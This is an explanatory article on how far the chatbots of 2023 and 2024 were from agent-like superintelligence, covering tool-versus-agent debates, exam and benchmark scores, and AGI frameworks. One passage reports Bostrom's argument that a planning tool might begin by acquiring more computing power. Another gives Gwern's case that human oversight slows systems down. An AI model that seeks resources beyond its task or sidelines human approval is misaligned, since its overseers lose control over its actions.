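# How far the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were from agent-like superintelligence, and how capability gaps between AI labs are judged

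## What is agent-like superintelligence, and which chatbots are measured against it?

An agent-like superintelligence would be an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work and pursues goals over many steps without someone directing each one. In 2023 and 2024, the strongest AI systems available were chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, which replied to messages. They could write working code and pass professional exams, but people who had followed the field for years disagreed sharply about how close they were to superintelligence.

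Some of the disagreement was about facts, and some came from confusing how capable a system is with how far it acts on its own. A robot vacuum cleaner acts on its own but is capable of very little. The chatbots were closer to being capable systems that did little on their own.

### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as a system of any kind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in practically every field that matters. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is smart only at chess. Bostrom names such narrower systems by their field, so a system far better than any engineer would be an "engineering superintelligence".

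A system that only matched people across the whole range of cognitive work would also fall short of superintelligence. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions vary so much that a Google DeepMind team proposed a graded scale, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also leaves open which humans set the standard. For chatbots, the stricter standard of the best specialists in each field is more useful, because GPT-4 already outscored most human test-takers on many written exams.

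Nothing in the definition requires the system to do anything on its own. It leaves open how the thing works inside and whether it has conscious experience. Bostrom takes up the question of action separately, by sorting possible superintelligences into four "castes":

- An oracle answers questions and does nothing else.
- A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly for very long-range objectives.
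- A tool has no goal-directed behavior by design, in the way that a spreadsheet has none.

A chatbot of 2023 resembles a weak oracle or a tool, depending on how one thinks about its inner workings. But the castes are not sharply separate. An oracle asked how to get something done can return step-by-step instructions, or even the source code for a genie, and a genie restricted to answering questions becomes an oracle. Bostrom concludes that the castes would ultimately unlock the same capabilities but allow their owners different precautions, since people can seal off an oracle from the world much more easily than a sovereign. If he is right, a sufficiently capable question-answering system is already close to being an agent.

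*Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, further distinguishes goal-directedness (how far a system acts on a set of preferences) from oversight (how much control humans keep while it runs). Less oversight usually goes with more goal-directedness, because a machine that gets less direction from people has to supply more of its own. There are exceptions, such as a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular books without aiming at any particular result. In the notes, even an AI that did an ordinary office job unsupervised would count as a "sovereign".

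So agency comes in degrees, and it can be quite humdrum. Researchers have not settled on a definition even now. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set OpenAI's description, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", beside Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science. The oldest of them, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which would let in a thermostat. They replace the yes-or-no question with four scales:

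- autonomy, or how much the system does without outside direction
- efficacy, or how much it can change its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are
- goal complexity, or how far it can break an aim into subgoals and juggle them
- generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can take on

Here, an "agent-like" system is good at pursuing a goal over many steps, choosing actions, using tools, and recovering from errors without a person stepping in.

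### Whether tools turn into agents

If capability and agency are separate, perhaps nobody needs to build an agent. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this using Google Maps as an example. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he says that both tools and agents first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given the data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A, along with the alternatives and the likely consequences, and leaves the choice to the user. He expected AGI to be a tool by default, since programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution.

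The engineer Eric Drexler greatly expanded the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In place of one superintelligent agent, he pictured a growing collection of AI services, including the service of developing new services. He uses translation as an example. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and much else, but its task would still end once it had turned one text into another. Optimizing it for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on translating, not on planning for the future of the world. Drexler argues that improving AI does not require an agent either, because AI research is itself a bundle of tasks that people can automate one at a time. He does not deny that there will be agents, but at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, he said that in this picture "agents are not central, they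 are products".

Bostrom had already argued that a software tool that searches very powerfully for a solution may find one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted. A user who carries out that solution gets the same bad result as if the software had acted itself. If the software also plans its own search, the best plan may start with acquiring more computing power, and the software would then be behaving like an agent even though nobody intended it to.

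Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that tools will lose out even if they are safe, for two reasons. One is economic. If a human who approves each decision accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, the whole process can speed up by at most a factor of 1/*h*, however fast the machine becomes. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can therefore never run more than twice as fast. As the machine improves further, the person also becomes a source of mistakes. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. The humans at first chose the moves, then picked among the program's suggestions, and eventually lost games by clicking on the wrong square.

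Gwern's other reason is that the best agent should be at least as intelligent as the best tool, since an agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act. He expects the agent to be more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up will learn more from the same resources. He also disputes the example of Google Maps, whose directions are useful only because drivers follow them, and when enough drivers do, the traffic changes.

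GPT-4 is evidence against the claim that high intelligence requires agency, because it acquired most of its ability from predicting a fixed body of text, without taking actions in the world. Gwern could answer that GPT-4 relies on "attention", a mechanism for giving some parts of the input more weight than others, which he lists as a form of action. But if weighting an input is an action, then nearly any good learning system is an agent, and the claim becomes much less informative. The economic half of the argument has held up better. By 2026 the leading labs all sold agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, explains that users want them and that building them makes business sense.

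Drexler's picture was also only partly right. Chatbots arrived as services, and agents followed as products. But he had expected broad ability to come from many narrower systems working together, whereas GPT-4 could translate, program and answer exam questions with a single network.

### How a chatbot of 2023 worked

GPT-4 is a reasonable example of these chatbots, since its rivals were built in broadly the same way. OpenAI outlined the method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) but did not disclose the model's size, its hardware or the make-up of its training data.

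The first stage is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that did come next more probable. Formally, training minimizes the sum of −log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens) over an enormous amount of text. Predicting the next line of a proof, a court judgment or a computer program takes some grasp of what the text is about, so the network learns a great deal from this simple objective.

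The network writes by repeating the same calculation. It produces a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

A network trained only this way continues documents, so it may respond to a question with more questions. The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains it to reply. People judge sample answers, a separate model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers that this model scores highly. This mostly changes the manner in which the chatbot responds. When OpenAI gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4 before and after this tuning, the two versions did equally well on average. But the tuning made GPT-4's stated confidence, which had closely matched its accuracy, a less reliable guide to whether it was right.

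This design has two limits. First, a chatbot can take account only of text inside its context window, the tokens that the network can process at once. For the standard GPT-4 at launch, that was 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 English words, including both the user's messages and the replies. Second, the parameters stay fixed after training, so the model learns nothing lasting from its users. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and each new conversation started with no record of earlier ones. In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature that saved notes and inserted them into later conversations, but the network itself still did not change. Drexler had argued that definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, although a system can have one without the other. GPT-4 was an example, since it had a lot of competence but had stopped learning.

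By default, such a system answers but does not pursue goals, partly because no computation takes place between messages. The user decides what happens next, checks whether the last step worked, and carries out any advice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this a "mediated" environment, one that an AI can affect only through people. The feedback training also contributes, because it rewards a good reply but not a project that succeeds three weeks later.

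The words "by default" matter in that sentence because a chatbot can act more like an agent when it is connected to other software. The text that these models learned from is full of people making plans and carrying them out, and Gwern noted that GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, could already imitate an agent convincingly. A chatbot given a goal and a list of permitted commands will write a plausible next command, but it needs other software to execute the command and show it the result. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, examine early versions for this sort of behavior. The group had to supply that software itself, and it used a simple loop that ran the code GPT-4 wrote and let it reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. Software of this kind is now called a scaffold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same underlying model can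 have very different agentic profiles depending on the tools and surroundings people give it. Any judgment about how agent-like GPT-4 was is therefore also a judgment about the software and tools it was used with.

### The models

These are the systems measured against superintelligence, with the month each first became available to at least some users.

| Model | Developer | First release |
|---|---|---|
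| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 |
| Grok-1 | xAI | November 2023 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google DeepMind | December 2023 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2024 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full) |

Developers kept updating models without renaming them, so a result for "GPT-4" may belong to any of several systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists separate versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro from May and September 2024, each with its own score.

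OpenAI trained o1, the model in the last row, with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This was a change of method, and Epoch AI counts o1's early versions as the first "reasoning models". The other models in the table are chatbots of the kind described above. For comparison, the strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

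### Three meanings of "how far"

People who asked how far these chatbots were from agent-like superintelligence could mean any of three things, and the answers need not agree.

Breadth of skill describes the range of cognitive work in which a system matches or beats people, and which people it matches or beats. Exams and expert problems measure it against a human baseline, such as the scores of students or working specialists. A chatbot can do very well on these tests without any agency.

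Length of unaided work is how much a system can get done before it needs help. The natural way to measure it is by the time a skilled person would take to do the same work. A task that takes a month has many more places to go wrong than one that takes ten minutes, and the worker has to notice and fix most of the errors alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a similar measure for the complexity of an AI system's goals.

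Calendar time is the number of years until such a system exists. No test of a model can measure it directly, because it depends on how fast later models improve. In 2023, a person could believe without contradiction that GPT-4 was nowhere near superintelligence in skill and that superintelligence might be only a few years away. Forecasting a date from a gap in skill requires an assumption about the pace of progress, and much of the disagreement was about that assumption.

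## How did the chatbots score against students, professionals and experts?

GPT-4 outscored most human test-takers on many written exams, but on one mathematics contest it did no better than someone guessing. Most of these results come from OpenAI's technical report, for which the company tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on about 30 exams. The best-known result is a bar exam score that OpenAI placed in the top 10% of test-takers, though that ranking turned out to depend heavily on which test-takers are included in the comparison.

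### The exams in OpenAI's report

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent past papers or on practice papers from purchased study guides. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt contained worked answers to similar questions, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation before it chose an answer. For most exams, the team adjusted this method on one paper, then tested GPT-4 once on a second paper of the same kind to get the final score. Contractors who had experience marking such essays graded the written answers. The percentiles mostly come from published score distributions.

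| Exam | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (to practice law) | 298 / 400 | about 90th | about 10th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 | about 88th | about 40th |
| GRE verbal (graduate admission) | 169 / 170 | about 99th | about 63rd |
| GRE quantitative | 163 / 170 | about 80th | about 25th |
| GRE writing | 4 / 6 | about 54th | about 54th |
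| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 / 150 | 99th–100th | 31st–33rd |
| AP Biology | 5 / 5 | 85th–100th | 62nd–85th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 / 5 | 43rd–59th | 0th–7th |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 60 / 150 | 45th–66th | 4th–8th |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating of 392 | below 5th | below 5th |

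American high school students take AP exams for university credit. GPT-4 got the top grade, a 5, on nine of the 15 exams OpenAI gave it, a 4 on four others, and a 2 on both English exams.

The AMC 10 is a contest of 25 multiple-choice questions for students in tenth grade and below. GPT-4 got five right, the average for random guessing among five options. It got ten right on the AMC 12, the version for older students, so luck probably played some part in both results.

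Codeforces gives its competitors a chess-style rating. OpenAI simulated GPT-4's entry in ten recent contests of about six problems each, allowing ten attempts per problem. In roughly half of the simulations, the model solved nothing and received a rating of zero, which lowered its average. Its rating for its best contest was about 1,300. On LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

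These results would be very strange in a person, because a student who came near the top of a national biology olympiad semifinal would hardly need to guess the answers on a mathematics paper for 15-year-olds.

In July 2023, Anthropic reported results on fewer exams for its rival model, Claude 2. According to Anthropic's *Claude 2*, the model answered 76.5% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, up from 73.0% for Claude 1.3. It scored above the 90th percentile on the GRE's reading and writing exams and did about as well as the median applicant on the quantitative exam. Claude 2, too, was better with words than with numbers, but it did far better than GPT-4 on GRE writing.

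### Where the 90th percentile came from

The bar exam result got most of the attention, partly because the improvement was so sudden. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5 got 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions right on a practice paper, against 25% for guessing. It predicted that a language model would pass that part of the exam "in the near future". GPT-4 came out three months later. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, who had helped to run the test, put GPT-4's combined score at 297, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. That was one point below OpenAI's figure and well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

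In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of OpenAI's percentile figure. The organization that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. A footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned a chart "generally available online". The best-known such charts come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

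But most people who take the bar exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than the July candidates. In the Illinois charts, the median is about 264 for February and 282 for July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with several other groups:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
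| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come directly from the Illinois charts, and the other two are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution. He set the mean at 287.6, twice the official first-timer average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, because examiners scale the essay scores to match the multiple-choice scores. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass rate, using σ = (*x* − μ)/*z*, where *x* is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share who failed. About 62% of the resulting distribution lies below GPT-4's score.

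To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, he then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beat 62% of first-timers, and about 31% of first-timers scored below 270, so it beat (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or about 45%, of those who passed. The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its tables also give 45%.

All of this assumes that GPT-4 scored 298, but the half of that score that comes from the essays is doubtful. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section 50 times, and GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right on average, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had found. Official essay graders train for the job, work from a detailed rubric, and first practice on a shared set of essays until their marks agree. GPT-4's graders were lawyers on the research team. They compared its essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, for which nobody had published marks,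 and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's.

Still, GPT-4 very probably did pass. Tech Brew (2024), reporting on the dispute, noted that a score of 297 is enough in every jurisdiction. GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 115 from the essays to reach Arizona's mark. In Martínez's table, an essay score of 115 is at about the 5th percentile of first-timers. The graders gave GPT-4's essays 140, so they would have had to overscore them by more than 25 points for its true total to fall below Arizona's mark.

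GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt and settings. In Martínez's tests, it got 70.9% of the questions right with almost no instructions and 79.5% with worked examples and the best settings. Among first-time test-takers, those scores rank at the 64th and 87th percentiles on the multiple-choice section. Claude 2's 76.5% lies inside this range, so it doesn't establish which of the two models had more legal knowledge.

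### What a pass says about a model

A bar exam works for people because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can answer 200 questions about contracts, torts and evidence has usually spent years reading cases, and can probably also interview a client or notice that a document is missing. Examiners test the first ability and infer the others. That inference is much weaker for a chatbot, as GPT-4 showed by scoring 86% on the theory paper for certified sommeliers without being able to taste wine.

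One reason is that the chatbots had been trained on so much text. Human candidates take the bar exam without books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively took it "open-book", because its parameters held so much of its training text. Large language models can easily recall rules that many people struggle to remember.

The chatbots' training data may also have included the exam questions. To check, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched the training data for them. It found none of the bar exam questions, 39% of the LSAT questions and 92% of the AP English Literature questions. It then scored the exams again without the questions it had found, and reported the lower of the two scores.

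Contamination seems to have made little difference overall. GPT-4 did worse on the LSAT questions in its training data (64% right) than on the others (84%), and it scored only a 2 on the English Literature exam despite having seen most of it in advance. But the check would miss reworded questions, and it does not account for the thousands of similar exercises in textbooks and on revision websites.

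Exam questions are also short and self-contained. The bar exam allows six hours for its 200 multiple-choice questions, or less than two minutes each, and half an hour for each of its six shorter essays. Its longest tasks take 90 minutes and come with all the documents a candidate needs. Candidates do not have to work out what the problem is or deal with the consequences of earlier mistakes. As Martínez points out, the exam does not cover the law of any particular state, and lawyers do not spend their working day answering multiple-choice questions.

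These are good reasons not to treat a pass as proof that a chatbot can do a lawyer's job, but the scores still show a large improvement. GPT-3.5 was also trained on an enormous amount of text and tested on the same kinds of short questions. Martínez estimates that it scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time bar candidates, and GPT-4 at the 62nd.

### GPQA: questions that search engines can't answer

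By late 2023, some researchers were writing tests that a model could not pass by having read the answers somewhere. In November, a group from New York University and Anthropic released one of the most widely used, GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* explains that the writers wanted questions that require reasoning from deep knowledge and that people cannot simply look up.

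The group checked this by giving the questions to two kinds of people, whose scores appear in the benchmark index labindex. Experts with doctorates, working in their own field, got 65% of the questions right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognized. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unlimited use of the web. Guessing would give 25%.

GPT-4 scored about 39% in the group's own tests, slightly better than clever non-specialists with a search engine and far below the specialists. This was a much weaker result than on the bar exam, where it had recently outscored most candidates.

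The human scores also need careful interpretation, because specialists disagreed with the answer key one time in three, and some of the fault may lie with the key. Most people now use Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and at most one in three non-experts did. Experts score higher on Diamond, at 81.3%, because the selection favored questions on which they had done well. The expert score also combines the results of specialists who each answered questions only in their own field, while a model has to answer in all three.

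The chatbots' scores rose quickly. On Diamond, Vals AI measured about 50% for GPT-4o and 51% for Grok-2, both from 2024, and 58% for the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 73%. Its successor, o3, scored 84%, passing the experts less than a year and a half after the test came out. By September 2026 the best score was 95.45%, a dozen models had scored about 93% or more, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 8% of the questions are faulty, according to labindex, so small differences among the top scores mean very little.

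### FrontierMath: problems that take mathematicians hours

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked them, and Epoch AI has kept nearly all of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and the fourth, added later, as research-level.

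The test's format leaves little room for luck. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A computer checks the answer and gives no partial credit. When the test came out, the best models available solved under 2% of its problems.

No single mathematician knows all the fields that the problems cover, so it was not obvious what humans would score. To find out, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT with about 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts in eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access for 23 questions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, scored 22%. That was better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined, if a problem counts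 as solved when any team solved it.

So whether the model beat the human baseline depends on whether "human" means a small team or a roomful of people. The time limit also matters, because it gave each team at most about one person-hour per question, and specialists typically need several. With a week, the humans would surely have done better, and the model would probably have gained much less from the extra time.

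FrontierMath scores are hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, OpenAI paid for the test and has access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 private problems in the fourth tier, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20.

Many of the FrontierMath problems also had errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and after human review Epoch AI put the share with errors at 42%. In June it released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board while the models' ranking stayed much the same. Some answers marked wrong on the old version had therefore been correct.

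Even so, most of the rise since 2024 must be real, because a faulty answer key cannot explain a score under 2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the fourth tier in 2025. AgentWiki's *FrontierMath Benchmark* lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 52% on the first three tiers and 40% on the fourth, apparently before the corrections. The writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) notes that the best models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, after 22 months.

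### What a low score can tell

It was fair to conclude from a score of 2% that the models of 2024 lacked something essential. GPT-4o could not do this kind of mathematics, and people who wanted help with research-level problems were right not to rely on it. But the score was nearly useless for predicting how long the gap would last.

Part of the reason is that errors compound over many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The model then solves a fraction *p*¹⁰ of such problems. At *p* = 0.7 that is about 3%, at 0.95 it is 60%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Real problems are messier than this, and a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes. But the example shows that a model can get most steps right and still score near zero, just like a model that can't even start the problem. It also shows how a moderate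 gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap.

Scores also depend on how researchers choose the questions. They write a new benchmark when the old ones have become too easy for models, so they look for questions that current models get wrong, and a low score at launch shows that they found them.

Even a careful attempt to find the limit of what models could solve went wrong. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times to see which problems it could solve at least once, since a problem that a model sometimes solves is one that its successors may solve reliably. It published the result as *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. That may have been true of models at the time, but the estimate counted problems with faulty answers as out of reach, and later models went well past the limit.

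High scores need the same caution. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written when OpenAI's o3-mini was new, points out that the model did about as well on the supposedly hardest problems of the original test as on the rest. The author doubted that this made o3-mini a research mathematician and guessed that some problems at every level needed fewer ideas than their writers had thought, though people who cannot see the problems have no good way to check this.

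Exam scores also have a more general limit. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, introduced another very hard exam because models already scored above 90% on popular older ones. It treats a high score as evidence of expertise on closed-ended questions, which have known answers that someone can check. A mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking, and may spend a year on one that turns out to have no good answer.

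Epoch AI has since moved in that direction. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a larger version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of research problems that mathematicians had not solved, so the human baseline starts at zero.

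## Was GPT-4 already a form of general intelligence?

GPT-4 would attempt almost any task a person could describe, but it did many of them badly. Those who called it an early general intelligence were impressed mainly by its range, while their critics pointed to its mistakes. Researchers have since built scales that account for both, and the two best known place GPT-4 well below a skilled or well-educated adult. The scales differ in which abilities they count and which people they compare a system with.

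### The "Sparks" paper

About a week after GPT-4's release in March 2023, a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and the team had tested an early, text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing the model. They concluded that people could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

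"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists endorsed in 1994, which covers the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. GPT-4 might have seen the standard benchmarks in training, so the researchers made up tasks that combined skills in unusual ways and judged the answers themselves.

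In one experiment, researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, and resting the laptop on the eggs. The older ChatGPT put the book on last and warned that the stack might not be very stable. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college in Indiana, include ChatGPT's answer. They also include a request for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, with every line rhyming, and GPT-4 wrote one. GPT-4 also drew a recognizable unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams, although it had learned from text alone.

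Answers like these are hard to explain as plain copying, because so little text combines eggs with laptops or number theory with verse. But they are single examples that the team picked, mostly without a scoring rule or a human baseline. The team called its own approach somewhat subjective and informal.

"Incomplete" meant that GPT-4 made up facts, struggled when the start of an answer depended on how the answer would end, and kept nothing from one session to the next. It therefore fell short of two parts of the 1994 definition the team had used, planning and learning from experience. The team called GPT-4 "only a first step" toward more generally intelligent systems, according to Lifeboat's *Microsoft Researchers Claim GPT-4 Is Showing "Sparks" of AGI* (2023), a repost of a news report.

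### A claim that outsiders could not check

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He thought the claim was too vague to be proved wrong, and asked whether a calculator, Siri or the 1960s chatbot Eliza might also be an early yet incomplete AGI. He also objected that outsiders could not examine the evidence, because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's architecture or training data. Without the data, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 had worked out an answer or had seen something very similar in training. The computer scientist Ernie Davis had told him that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to its training data, which would spoil new test questions soon after people thought of them.

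The calculator is a weak comparison, since it can't attempt most tasks. But Marcus was right that the team never said what result would have counted against their claim. His complaint about secrecy has become less serious. Outsiders never got to test the early version, but they could give the public GPT-4 questions written after its training. GPQA did this, and GPT-4's score of 39% was clearly better than guessing, though not by a wide margin.

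Aguilera Briones writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. That is mostly true, although the dispute over contamination was about facts.

### The case that AGI had already arrived

In October 2023, the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went much further, and argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT, Claude and their rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and hard to use by modern standards.

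Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that earlier AI systems did only the tasks their engineers had chosen, whereas a chatbot could take on a new task from a description or a few examples. It could also handle almost any topic and dozens of languages, and some models worked with images or sound. They accepted that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but argued that people make mistakes too and that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, "which is a whole other project". They suspected that many skeptics were attached to rival theories of AI, wanted humans to be special, or worried about the economic consequences.

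The comparison with ENIAC overstates what the chatbots could do. A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, even if slowly, whereas a chatbot can accept any request and still get it wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also claimed that the models performed "competently" at nearly any human task that could be posed in words and measured. GPT-4's poor results on the AMC 10 and Codeforces contradict this, since both contests consist of written problems with measurable answers.

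Marcus (2023) replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He compared the essay to a 1960s belief, which he attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that computer vision could be solved in a single summer.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, compared nine definitions of AGI and separated generality, the range of tasks a system can do, from performance, how well it does them compared with people. This distinction gave the two sides a way to describe their disagreement. The team agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality was crucial, but argued that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet perform well enough across its range of tasks.

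| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
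| Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is based on its performance on most tasks, and it may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding, but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

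This seems about right for GPT-4, but it was a judgment, not a measurement. The team did not propose a benchmark, list the tasks, or say what share of them a system must master. The choice of comparison group can also decide the result. By Martínez's estimates, GPT-4 outscored 62% of first-time bar candidates but slightly fewer than half of those who passed. So GPT-4 was either above or just below the Competent threshold on that exam, depending on whether people who fail count as skilled.

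Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher levels practical, but people still choose how much control to hand over, and they may have good reasons to give a very capable system little autonomy. The team thought an Emerging AGI would probably work as a consultant and might work as a collaborator, but expected fully autonomous agents to need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Companies have since sold agents without waiting for agreement that a model had reached that level.

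Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework divides systems into "narrow" and "general", although generality comes in degrees. They propose a scale from G.0 to G.5, where a program that masters one game is at G.1 and a system that can handle every human cognitive task is at G.5. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3, the level for systems that work across several areas but not most.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is much better for describing how broad a system is than how well it performs. As Lassiter and Bent explain, Morris and colleagues grade general systems by a minimum standard of performance, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count the amount and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Without a precise standard for "mastered", a model could move up or down a level depending on how generous the assessor is. Because GPT-3.5 is placed at G.3, the scale also can't show much of GPT-4's improvement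 unless GPT-4 had mastered most areas of human thinking.

### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical score to replace such judgments. It defines an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The score covers ten broad abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

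| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
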